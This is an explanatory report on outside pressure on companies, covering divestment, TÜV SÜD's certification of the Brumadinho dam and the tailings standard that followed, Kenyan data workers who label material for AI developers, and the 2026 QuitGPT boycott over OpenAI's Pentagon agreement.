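Part of the explanation is that when a university sells its shares, another investor buys them, and the company neither receives nor loses any money. The sale can hurt the company only if the remaining investors demand a higher return for holding the shares. For example, a company that earns $100 million a year indefinitely is worth $1.25 billion if investors want an 8% return. If divestment pushes the required return up to 8.1%, the company's value falls to about $1.235 billion, a loss of 1.2%. Even that loss matters little to a company that does not need to issue new shares, though it would matter more to an AI developer raising billions for data centres.

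The study can detect only sudden changes. Investors had known for years that General Motors built cars in South Africa, so a slow loss of goodwill would not show up on the day of an announcement. By contrast, the killings of activists that lowered mining companies' share prices were news and raised doubts about particular mines.

Ivo Welch later told a University of California audience that even the 1986 act's embargo "seemed to have zero effect economically", according to the Daily Bruin (2014). Sam Appel, a student campaigner for fossil-fuel divestment who attended the lecture, called divestment a political tool rather than an economic one. The apartheid campaign partly supports Appel's view, since years of argument on campuses and in city councils helped build the majority in Congress that overrode Reagan's veto.

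Withholding credit had a much quicker effect than selling shares. In the summer of 1985, after the South African government declared a state of emergency, Chase Manhattan stopped renewing short-term loans to South African borrowers, and other banks followed. The currency fell, and within weeks the government had frozen repayments on much of its foreign debt. The banks feared default as well as protesters. Their withdrawal worked quickly because a borrower cannot wait for a less scrupulous lender once a loan falls due, while a company can carry on as before when its shares change hands.

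### The certificate at Brumadinho

On 25 January 2019 a dam collapsed at the Córrego do Feijão iron ore mine near Brumadinho, in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais. The dam held tailings, the ground rock and water left over when a mine processes ore. The mine belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest iron ore producers, which had offices and a canteen directly below the dam. The mud killed 270 people. The victims' families count 272 deaths because two of the dead were pregnant.

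Vale had raised the dam in stages by the upstream method, in which each new bank rests partly on the tailings already behind it. The method is cheap, but if waterlogged tailings suddenly lose their strength, the bank above them gives way. Engineers express the margin against failure as a safety factor, the strength of the structure divided by the load on it. At a factor of 1, the dam is about to fail.

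In September 2018, four months before the collapse, the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD certified the dam as stable. TÜV SÜD is a testing company based in Munich, separate from TÜV Rheinland, whose auditors had visited Rana Plaza. According to Brazilian investigators, its engineers had calculated a safety factor of 1.09 for a sudden failure of the waterlogged tailings, below a recommended minimum of 1.3.

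ECCHR's *Dammbruch von Brumadinho* (2026) describes TÜV SÜD's conflict of interest in certifying Vale's dam. Several other companies Vale wanted to hire had refused to certify it because of safety defects. Internal emails suggest that TÜV SÜD's Brazilian staff feared Vale would end its other business with them if they refused too. The criminal investigation found that they then lowered the standard until the dam met it. ECCHR supports the criminal complaint against TÜV SÜD, so this is one side's account. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany (re role in Brumadinho dam collapse)* similarly describes new and faulty calculation methods. It adds that the subsidiary reported drainage problems in March 2018 and that its recommendations were largely ignored.

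TÜV SÜD denies the allegations. Its lawyers argued that the probable cause was drilling and blasting on the day of the collapse, for which Vale was responsible (AP, 2021). They may be right about the trigger, but a safety margin is meant to let a dam survive drilling, heavy rain or a small earthquake, and the certificate stated that the margin was adequate.

Like the clothing factories that hired their own auditors, Vale chose and paid the firm that checked it. A company that can approach another certifier after each refusal will probably find one willing to sign. Vale also had more at stake than a factory facing a failed audit. According to Pogust Goodhead's *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026), lawyers for the victims argue that the certificates were crucial to keeping the mine open, and that without them there would have been evacuations,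 restrictions on the mine and public warnings.

Vale lost about a quarter of its market value, roughly $19 billion, on the first trading day after the collapse. Industry Europe's *Brumadinho dam case brought against Germany's TUV SUD* reports that some European investors blacklisted the company, and that it later agreed to a $7 billion settlement. The share price had recovered by the end of 2020 as iron ore prices rose. Much of the initial fall probably reflected the expected cost of damages and closed mines rather than moral disapproval, which is consistent with the weak results of the apartheid boycott.

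### The investors' questions

The Church of England Pensions Board and the Council on Ethics of the Swedish AP funds, which invest part of Sweden's state pension money, questioned mining companies instead of simply selling their shares. They brought investors together in London in March and April 2019. In a Church of England statement, the Pensions Board's Adam Matthews called the information that companies published about their dams "largely inadequate".

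In April the Church of England Pensions Board and the Swedish Council on Ethics asked 683 listed mining and energy companies to publish details of every tailings facility under their control within 45 days. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Church of England Pensions Board & Swedish Council on Ethics request full disclosure* reports that 96 investors managing $10.3 trillion supported the request. One question was whether an independent engineer had ever declined to confirm a dam as stable, even if another firm later approved it. An honest answer before 2019 would have revealed the refusals to confirm the Brumadinho dam as stable.

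By mid-June more than 200 companies had released data. Claims Journal (2019) reported that investors with a combined $12.5 trillion could review their stakes in companies that stayed silent. The organizers promised those companies "intense engagement", according to the Church of England. They later widened the request to 726 companies.

The Church of England later reported that companies making up 65% of the industry's market value had replied to the request, including 45 of the 50 largest listed miners. The public database built from their answers covers 1,853 facilities owned by 105 companies. That is only about one in seven of the companies that received the request, but some of the others had no tailings to report.

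Pension funds could get answers without a contract because answering was easy for the companies and those that stayed silent stood out. The questions raised the chance that someone would notice a dangerous dam before it failed. But the companies supplied the answers themselves, and the investors had no engineers on site to check them.

### What the standard requires

The investors also wanted a common standard for managing mine-waste dams. The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a UN-backed investor network, commissioned one with the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM), which represents many of the largest mining companies. Bruno Oberle, a former Swiss environment minister, led the work, and the three bodies published the Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management in August 2020. The standard has 77 auditable requirements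 under 15 principles, and its overall goal is zero harm to people and the environment (Mining Indaba, *Safer, smarter, stronger*, 2025).

Several rules are stricter for dams whose failure would do more harm, however unlikely that failure may be. A dam is rated "very high" consequence if its failure would probably kill 10 to 100 people, and "extreme" if it would probably kill more. At these sites the company must appoint an independent board of experts to review the dam, and commission a separate outside safety review at least every five years. At other sites a single senior reviewer is enough, and the safety reviews can be up to ten years apart.

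Several of the standard's requirements address the failings at Brumadinho. The company must name a senior executive accountable for its dams and an engineer responsible for each facility. It must tell nearby communities about the danger and rehearse emergency plans with them. Reviewers must certify in writing that they have avoided conflicts of interest, and the same contractor may not carry out consecutive safety reviews of a dam. That rule limits repeat business, but the company still selects and pays the reviewer, unlike in the Gujarat experiment.

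ICMM's members promised that all their "extreme" and "very high" sites would meet the standard by August 2023 and the rest by August 2025. Other companies could choose whether to adopt it, so the Pensions Board pressed them by announcing that it would vote against the chairs of those that did not commit. The Church of England's *Investor Action to Target Companies Not Implementing Global Industry Standard on Tailings* reports that 183 companies had yet to confirm, including Southern Copper, Grupo México and the Saudi Arabian Mining Company. All three have a controlling shareholder that can outvote any pension fund.

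By January 2024, five years after the collapse, 77 companies representing about 52% of the listed industry's value had committed to the standard. Another 36 were reviewing it or using a Canadian alternative, and the Church of England said it would publish the names of 126 smaller companies that had not confirmed. The Pensions Board manages only about £3.5 billion, so its own votes rarely decide the outcome. Its influence comes from leading a coalition that held $20 trillion when the voting policy began, although not every member voted the same way.

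### Conformance by 2025

ICMM's members missed their second deadline. In 2025, 67% of their 836 facilities fully conformed to the standard and 33% partly conformed, according to Creamer Media's *ICMM report shows full GISTM conformance lagging* (2025). In Africa, 62% of 115 facilities fully conformed. But Freeport-McMoRan, an American copper producer, reached full conformance at all its relevant sites, according to CIM Magazine's *ICMM reports two thirds of tailings facilities now in full conformance*.

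A site can fall short because a document is missing, so these figures don't mean that a third of the dams are unsafe. Many of the sites with the later deadline would also threaten few lives if they failed. A dam that conforms can still fail. In a conference paper on the standard, Cartwright credits it with bringing dams to the attention of company boards and increasing investment in monitoring, but stresses that conditions at a dam change and that conformance is not an end point.

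A bigger problem is that the figures are totals of what ICMM members disclosed about themselves, as Dodgson notes in *ICMM publishes report on members' collective progress towards full conformance with GISTM*. ICMM set no fine for missing the deadline, and its count leaves out most of the world's dams, including those of many state-owned and smaller companies. In February 2025 a tailings dam failed at a Zambian copper processing plant owned by a Chinese state-controlled group, and acidic waste reached the Kafue River, a source of drinking water for millions of people. European pension funds have little influence over a company like that.

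### The missing auditor

The standard needed an inspector independent of the mining companies, and the investors had planned for one from the start, hoping to launch an institute by the end of 2021. UNEP and PRI wrote its terms of reference that year, and an advisory panel met through 2022 and 2023, according to the Church of England. The Global Tailings Management Institute did not open until early 2025, in South Africa. UNEP describes the institute's task as overseeing independent audits and certifying facilities against the standard.

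By November 2026, more than six years after the standard appeared, the institute was still writing its audit protocols and had not certified any dams. Earthworks' *Civil Society Calls for Transparency and Independence in the Global Tailings Management Institute* (2026), an open letter from 14 organizations including Oxfam and Public Citizen, complains that the institute abruptly cancelled a Denver workshop on its progress without explanation. The groups asked for a timetable and written guarantees of the institute's independence.

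The critics' doubts about independence are reasonable, because ICMM is one of the institute's three founders and represents the companies the institute will judge. UNEP and PRI make the institute more independent of the industry than the chemical association's self-assessments were. But that will matter little if mining companies choose the auditors or can keep their findings private. The groups want to see the audit protocols because they should settle both questions.

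Campaigners also object that the standard allows companies to use the upstream method and to build new dams above people's homes, both of which Brazilian law now bans. The standard's defenders can answer that a ban would have driven away companies in countries with no such law, and that outside review may catch a badly built dam of any type. The argument about outside review depends on the reviewers being independent and competent. The Brazilian bans are easier to enforce because an inspector can tell from a drawing whether a new dam breaks them.

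Despite legislation in Brazil, ECCHR sees no guarantee that mining there has become fundamentally safer. It notes that in August 2025 Vale and another company resumed mining at Jangada, part of the same complex as the collapsed dam, under the licence that had covered the dam.

### The cases against the certifier

Unlike the auditors of Rana Plaza and Ali Enterprises, TÜV SÜD faces a large claim, about €600 million. The municipality of Brumadinho and relatives of a dead engineer sued the German parent company in Munich, and the case now has more than 1,500 claimants. Parents, children and partners of the dead each seek about €680,000. The Munich court applies Brazilian law, because European rules generally apply the law of the country where the harm happened.

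The main question in the damages suit against TÜV Süd is whether the parent company is liable for what its Brazilian subsidiary did. KNA, a German Catholic news agency, reported in *Schadenersatzprozess gegen TÜV-Süd wegen Staudammbruch geht weiter* (2026) that the technical experts' opinions had still not arrived in late November 2026. The court scheduled hearings for 2, 3 and 10 December. Engineers who certified the dam were due to testify, according to Nascimento's *Engenheiros que atestaram estabilidade de barragem da Vale em Brumadinho serão ouvidos* (2026).

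If the claimants win, certifiers will have to weigh the fee for a doubtful certificate against possible damages for hundreds of deaths. If the claimants lose on whether the parent company is responsible, certifiers will learn that a local subsidiary can shield the rest of the group. Victims of an earlier Brazilian dam collapse, at Mariana in 2015, have already had some success abroad. The High Court in London found the mining company BHP liable in November 2025, and the Court of Appeal refused it permission to appeal in May 2026.

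Criminal cases have moved even more slowly. Brazilian prosecutors filed charges in February 2020, but arguments about which court should hear them lasted almost three years. The trial of 16 Vale and TÜV SÜD employees opened in February 2026, according to ECCHR's *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees*, and hearings are scheduled until May 2027. In Munich, prosecutors have been investigating a TÜV SÜD manager on suspicion of negligent homicide since 2019 without deciding whether to bring charges. They said in May 2026 that they expected to finish by early 2027. ECCHR's *Brumadinho-Dammbruch* warns that the time limit for prosecution expires in January 2029.

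## Data workers in Kenya and the AI companies that rely on them

AI developers, like clothing brands, rely on low-paid workers abroad whom they do not employ. Data workers prepare and check the material that AI models learn from. Some label examples, for instance by marking which sentences contain a threat. Others choose the better of two answers from a model, and the developer trains the model on their choices. The most distressing work is sorting violent or sexual text, images and video so that software can learn to block it. Content moderators, who decide which posts a social network should remove, see much the same material.

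One outsourcing firm, Sama, employed people in Nairobi for both kinds of work. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract* describes Sama's origins in 2008 as a social enterprise that promised dignified digital work to people in low-income communities. Sama was based in San Francisco and had workers in Kenya, Uganda and India. Its clients included Google, Microsoft and Meta, the owner of Facebook.

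The developer pays the outsourcing firm an hourly rate and sends it the material with instructions. The firm hires the workers, sets their wages and arranges any counselling. If the developer is criticized for bad conditions, it can reply, as Nike did in the early 1990s, that the workers are not its employees.

### Sama's work for OpenAI

Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, described one such contract for TIME magazine, using internal documents from both companies and interviews with four Sama employees. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3 was prone to producing violent, sexist and racist text. To keep such text out of ChatGPT, OpenAI wanted a second program to filter it, which required labelled examples. From November 2021 OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages to label, some of which described child sexual abuse, murder or torture in graphic detail.

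OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama worth about $200,000 in total. About three dozen workers labelled the passages in teams that covered sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Sama disputed much of what the workers told Perrigo.

| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counselling | Rare, and for some only in groups | Individual and group sessions, available at any time |
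| OpenAI's hourly rate | $12.50 | $12.50, which also covered buildings, benefits and supervisors |

For comparison, the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour. All four employees said the work had scarred them mentally. OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health. It also said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit material.

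Better pay would have cost OpenAI very little. At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 buys 16,000 hours of work. On Perrigo's figures, an extra $2 an hour, passed on in full, would have at least doubled every labeller's wage for about $32,000 plus tax. By January 2023 OpenAI was reportedly in talks with investors at a $29 billion valuation. The cost of compliance, C in the inequality p(S + R) > C, was tiny, but OpenAI had made the workers no promise it could breach, and few customers knew the workers existed.

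Sama ended the work in early 2022, eight months ahead of schedule. It blamed a separate pilot project to collect images for OpenAI, for which it had delivered 1,400 images. A billing document listed some of them under OpenAI's label for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had added illegal categories after the work began. OpenAI called this a miscommunication, and said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them.

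The workers said their managers had given another reason for ending the OpenAI work, a TIME article of 14 February 2022 about Sama's moderators for Facebook. Three days after it appeared, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the firm would wind down the work. Both accounts may be true. Either way, the publicity concerned Sama's work for Facebook, and the public did not learn of its OpenAI contract until January 2023, ten months after the last delivery.

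Most of the labellers moved to lower-paid work and lost a monthly bonus of about $70 on top of their basic salary of $170. Others lost their jobs. Managers explained that they didn't want to expose staff to such material again. "We replied that for us, it was a way to provide for our families," one worker said.

### Contracts that ended after bad publicity

The OpenAI contract was the first of several that ended after bad publicity.

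| Client and work | End of contract | Who ended it | Effect on workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, text labelling | March 2022 | Sama | About three dozen moved to lower-paid work or dismissed |
| zeroG, a Lufthansa subsidiary | After February 2022 | zeroG | Not reported |
| Meta, Facebook moderation | March 2023 | Sama | About 200 jobs lost |
| Meta, smart-glasses footage | April 2026 | Meta | Redundancy notices for 1,108, most of them on this contract |

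zeroG also had Sama remove evidence of their relationship from its website. In January 2023 Sama gave up all work with sensitive content, including a Facebook contract worth $3.9 million. Some of the moderators who lost their jobs also lost their work permits, according to Criddle and Murgia (2023), in *Meta closes east African content moderation hub run by Sama*. Meta moved the work to another contractor, Majorel. Platformer's *The content moderation problem that isn't going away* notes that another outsourcing firm, Cognizant, had already left the business.

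The 2026 case concerned Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, which the company had advertised as "built with privacy at their core". On 27 February two Swedish newspapers reported that Sama's staff in Nairobi were labelling footage from the glasses, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses*. Workers described watching users undress, use the toilet and have sex. Fortune (2026) reports that a federal lawsuit in the United States quickly followed. Because the victims included Meta's own customers, the company had more to lose than it did over the workers' trauma.

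Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months later. On 16 April, Sama gave 1,108 employees six days' notice that they would lose their jobs, according to WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* (2026). Other data workers who are thinking of talking to a journalist will have noticed the timing, though it doesn't prove that Meta left because of the reports.

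There is less evidence that clients raised standards. Facebook told TIME that it requires its contractors to "provide industry-leading pay, benefits and support". In April 2026 Sama said that its teams received living wages, full medical benefits and on-site counselling, according to Citizen Digital's *Samasource to fire 1,108 employees*. These are the companies' own descriptions, and workers contradicted similar assurances that Sama gave in 2023. Sama tightened its checks on new contracts after the dispute over OpenAI's images, which may have kept out illegal material but did not raise wages.

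A firm that stops exposing its staff to images of rape has arguably done the right thing, but someone else then does the work, perhaps in a place where no journalist has looked. The record suggests that clients and contractors mostly moved the work or dropped it. Anti-sweatshop campaigns in Indonesia also closed some plants, but they raised wages substantially at the targeted firms. No comparable study of data work exists, so improvements may have gone unmeasured.

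### The Kenyan lawsuits

The strongest pressure has come from the courts. Nothias follows three suits against Meta in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*. Moderators brought two of them, so neither is directly about training AI models, but both concern the question that matters to data workers: whether a client is responsible for its contractor's staff.

Daniel Motaung, a former moderator from South Africa, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and union busting. Earlier that year, TIME had reported that some recruits thought they were taking call-centre jobs. Meta argued that a Kenyan court had no authority over it because it is incorporated in the United States and Ireland. Motaung's lawyers pointed out that Meta offers its products in Kenya and earns advertising revenue there, and in February 2023 a judge kept Meta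 in the case.

In March 2023, 183 moderators sued over the closure of the Facebook operation, alleging that Meta had told Majorel not to hire anyone who had worked for Sama. The court found that Meta was their "true employer", partly because the moderators reviewed posts on Meta's own software. An AI developer whose contractors use its labelling tools could face the same argument.

In June 2023 the court ordered Sama to keep paying the moderators and ordered Facebook to provide psychiatric care. Mediation under a former chief justice failed, and the moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the other side of "buying time". In December the court refused to hold Meta in contempt. In September 2024, 28 months after Motaung filed his suit, the Court of Appeal allowed both suits to proceed. By comparison, unions settled their first arbitration under the Bangladesh Accord in 17 months.

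The third suit is closer to a case about harm from an AI model, because it concerns a bystander and software that decides what people see. Its petitioners, two Ethiopians and a Kenyan human rights group, say that Facebook's algorithms amplified hate speech during the war in Tigray. Gunmen killed one petitioner's father, the chemistry professor Meareg Amare, in November 2021 after hostile posts identified him as Tigrayan. The petitioners want a $1.6 billion fund for victims and enough moderators who know the local languages. The High Court accepted jurisdiction in April 2025, and the case was due back there on 12 November 2026, according to *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026).

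These suits can bind Meta in a way that no code does, but none of the three had reached a trial judgment by March 2026. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that another 30 former moderators are claiming 3.6 billion shillings (roughly $28 million) from Meta and Sama.

So far the contractor has suffered more than its client. Perrigo (2026), in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, reports that Sama told creditors in November 2026 that it was winding down and selling its assets, citing the lawsuits. If Sama's money goes to its creditors, the moderators will have to look mainly to Meta for compensation. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, reports that the Oversight Lab, a human rights group, has since called for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

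### The Kenyan government

Kenya competes for outsourcing jobs much as Bangladesh competed for clothing orders. *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports that Sama took its legal troubles to President William Ruto. In December 2024 Ruto told a public meeting that the government had changed the law so that nobody could take firms like Sama to court again, but Nation reported that he was still preparing to sign the bill.

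Tech workers asked the High Court to strike the measure down, arguing that the Senate had passed it unconstitutionally after heavy lobbying by technology companies. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of their petition, they also said the majority leader had confirmed that companies threatened to withdraw their investments. A law of this kind would bind the workers instead of the companies. It would also weaken private pressure on a business the government wants, as Mato Grosso did with the soy moratorium.

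The courts and the data protection regulator have been less accommodating. Judges have repeatedly ruled against Meta on jurisdiction, and on 31 March 2026 the regulator confirmed that it had opened its own investigation into the glasses, according to HapaKenya (2026). The regulator can issue binding decisions, but this investigation concerns the privacy of people the glasses filmed, not the pay or health of the workers who watched the footage.

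### Unions, ratings and guidelines

Data workers have also organised. After TIME's first report, moderators in Nairobi voted to form a union, according to Columbia Journalism Review. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) reports that by October 2023 people who had worked on content for Meta, TikTok and ChatGPT were campaigning together. A union vote alone does not bind an employer or the employer's client, and no AI developer is known to have signed an agreement with these workers.

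The voluntary schemes are weaker still:

- Partnership on AI, a coalition of AI organizations, publishes guidelines that ask developers to pay data workers a living wage. OpenAI was a member when Perrigo's report appeared. A member that ignores the guidelines faces no penalty.
- Fairwork, a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, scores companies out of ten on pay, conditions, contracts, management and worker representation. A public score can embarrass a firm, but a low one costs it nothing unless clients or workers act on it.
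- The AI Company Data Initiative, which the Thomson Reuters Foundation supports, gives companies a free framework for mapping risks such as poor conditions in data labelling. Each company assesses itself, as American chemical makers did under the early Responsible Care code.

Domagala (2026), writing for the foundation in *What's next for human rights and tech*, also recommends that companies put fair pay and good conditions into their contracts with data suppliers. Usually only the client could enforce such a clause against the supplier, and the client has little reason to sue over wages that it would end up paying for.

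### What the garment campaigns had

The Accord made brands disclose their suppliers, but OpenAI does not name its outsourcing firms, and Perrigo could not establish whether other firms had worked on the same project. The researcher Adio Dinika told the news site Rest of World, in an article that Business and Human Rights Resource Centre republished, that hiring through intermediaries allows technology companies to limit their responsibility. Even former employees struggle to get information. Richard Mathenge, who co-founded the group Techworkers Community Africa, asked the outsourcing firm Teleperformance for its data on a former employee and had received very little after a month. Teleperformance says it contacts people within 14 days of a request.

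The garment campaigns could also point to Rana Plaza, a disaster with a date, a death toll and photographs. But data workers' psychological trauma builds up over months, and doctors diagnose it one person at a time. This invisibility hurts the workers in politics as well as in the press. SOMO's *The human cost of Big Tech's power* contrasts them with Kenya's ride-hailing drivers, who organised in public and limited how far ride-hailing companies could weaken a cap on commissions.

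The global union federations co-signed the Bangladesh Accord, so they could take a brand to arbitration without first proving that it employed anyone there. Kenya's moderators can sue, but they spent more than two years arguing about whether Kenyan courts had jurisdiction over Meta.

Data workers also have no protection against a client leaving. Under the Accord, brands promised steady orders, which made it harder for them to respond to an inspector's report by switching suppliers. AI developers have made no such promise to the firms that label their data, and moving the work requires little more than another office with computers and an internet connection.

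## The 2026 ChatGPT boycott over military use

Few ChatGPT users had heard of the Kenyan workers who labelled text for OpenAI, but many more heard about the company's agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February 2026, because Anthropic, a rival developer, had refused the Pentagon's terms a day earlier and the government had punished it. A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to leave ChatGPT. The campaign's supporters had more direct leverage than the campaigners against grain traders, because OpenAI sells subscriptions to the public.

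### Anthropic's refusal and the government's label

Military and intelligence staff already used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, on the government's classified networks for tasks such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. Anthropic's contracts ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion, describes how the dispute began. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept it.

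Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a powerful model could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. His objection to autonomous weapons was narrower: he said they might prove essential one day, but current models were too unreliable, and Anthropic had offered to help improve them.

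The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any legal purpose, without restrictions set by a supplier. According to Amodei, it threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and invoke the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats were contradictory, since the Pentagon would be treating Claude as both dangerous and essential.

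Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Challenge Any Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026) reports that President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon announced that it was labeling the company a supply chain risk. The formal letters followed on 3 March. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that no American company had received the label before. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

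### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI had held a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million since June 2025. On 27 February 2026, the day Anthropic's deadline expired, OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified work as well. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. Tech Policy Press found this perplexing, since the first two looked like the demands that had caused Anthropic's talks to fail.

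The published wording explains part of the difference. The Pentagon may use the models for "all lawful purposes", and the limits mostly refer to existing law. For example, the clause on autonomous weapons bars a model from independently directing them only where law, regulation or the Pentagon's own policy requires human control.

OpenAI responds that the contract is only one of several protections. It says the models run in the cloud and not on weapons or other devices in the field, OpenAI controls the filters around them, and its security-cleared staff stay involved. It also says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing, so later changes in the law would not loosen the limits. OpenAI considers these safeguards stronger than those in Anthropic's original contract. It asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms and said Anthropic should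 not have received the label.

### What QuitGPT counted

QuitGPT began before the Pentagon agreement. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* traces it to the news that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a group supporting Trump. The organizers also objected that the American immigration agency used a ChatGPT-based tool in recruitment and that the chatbot could harm users' mental health.

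The campaign's published total grew quickly.

| When | Organizers' total |
|---|---|
| Soon after the launch | 17,000 |
| Mid-February 2026 | 700,000 |
| 2 March | 1.5 million |
| Later that week | 2.5 million |
| Later in 2026 | 4.5 million |

The first figure counted people who had pledged on the website that they had cancelled or would cancel. Later figures used broader criteria. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports that the 2.5 million included people who had cancelled, promised to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott on social media. According to TechRounder, the campaign's website described the number as an estimate based on signatures, social media shares and "credible app usage data". Someone who signed the pledge and shared it twice could presumably be counted three times, and someone who never had an account could also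 be counted.

Others repeated the totals less carefully. OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, took the organizers' claim of 1.5 million and stated as fact that the campaign had mobilized that many people.

Even if all 2.5 million had cancelled a $20 monthly plan, OpenAI would have lost only $150 million a quarter, under 3% of its $5.7 billion revenue in the first quarter of 2026.

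### What users did

Independent estimates show a sharp reaction. They come from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks apps, and are reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). On Saturday 28 February, American uninstalls of ChatGPT were 295% higher than the day before, and over the first four days they averaged three times the previous month's rate. One-star reviews rose by 775% on the Saturday. Claude rose to first place in Apple's American app store from 124th a month earlier, and on 2 March it had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

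In the interview *Raving Against the Machine*, the organizers put the increase in uninstalls at almost 600%, about twice Sensor Tower's figure for the Saturday.

Uninstalls overstate the loss, because many people who delete an app weren't using it much, and subscribers who delete it keep paying until they cancel. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday, but Sensor Tower found that they were only 2% lower than a week earlier. Worldwide, ChatGPT's daily users rose by 3% on the Monday, and its mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's.

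The surge in uninstalls faded within about two months. Uninstalls were 413% higher than a year earlier in March and 132% higher in April, according to Sensor Tower figures reported in Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026). But ChatGPT's weekly users had grown from about 400 million to 900 million in the year to February. If users had kept deleting the app at the same rate per person, that growth alone would have raised uninstalls by about 125%, so most of April's increase may have had nothing to do with the Pentagon.

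The longer record draws on Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) for estimates of each app's share of American daily users. The user totals come from The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026), and the subscriber and revenue figures come from press reports citing people familiar with OpenAI's finances.

| | Before the agreement | Spring 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
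| ChatGPT's share of US daily users | 45.3% (January) | 38.1% (April) | |
| Claude's share | 1.5% (January) | 13.1% (April) | |
| ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide | 900 million (February) | | Almost 1 billion (July) |
| Paying ChatGPT subscribers | 47 million (end of 2025) | 55 million (end of March) | Over 50 million (July) |
| OpenAI's quarterly revenue | | $5.7 billion (first quarter) | $10 billion (third quarter) |

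The clearest sign that some people switched is that Claude's share of daily users rose from about 4% in February to 10% in March. But ChatGPT's share was already falling, and March was its fourth monthly decline in a row. Anthropic had also just released a feature for importing a user's saved memory, which made switching easier.

The subscriber numbers are harder to interpret because large changes in subscriptions could mask the effect of a boycott. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Had A Negative 122% Non-GAAP Operating Margin In Q1 2026*, suggests that a cheaper plan with advertising accounts for much of the growth to 55 million subscribers. The Information reports that OpenAI had forecast an 80% fall in subscribers to its $20 plan in 2026, as people moved to the cheaper one.

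None of these sources tracks individual users, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many of those who left came back. Overall, the company replaced the users it lost. It was missing its sales targets in April, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) links to Anthropic's gains among programmers and businesses. Revenue then rose by almost 50% between the second and third quarters, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes this to new models, price cuts and AI agents. The campaign was still recruiting in June (Caswell, *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, 2026), but by then its effect on sales was too small to detect.

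### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI amended the contract on 2 March, three days after reaching the agreement. The new wording forbids the Pentagon to use OpenAI's system "intentionally" to spy on Americans at home. It also covers personal data bought from commercial sellers, the gap Amodei had described. OpenAI said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the original deal "opportunistic and sloppy".

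QuitGPT's organizers see this as proof that public pressure works, and the timing supports them. But OpenAI researcher Noam Brown also criticized the original wording, saying publicly that it had left legitimate questions unanswered, particularly about legal forms of surveillance. TechRadar reports that he also argued that people's safety should not depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies. Staff are costly to replace, so doubts inside the company may have mattered as much as the cancellations.

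The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" in the new wording could allow searches for other things that also pick up Americans' data. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) cites a report that nobody had formally signed the revised agreement by 3 March.

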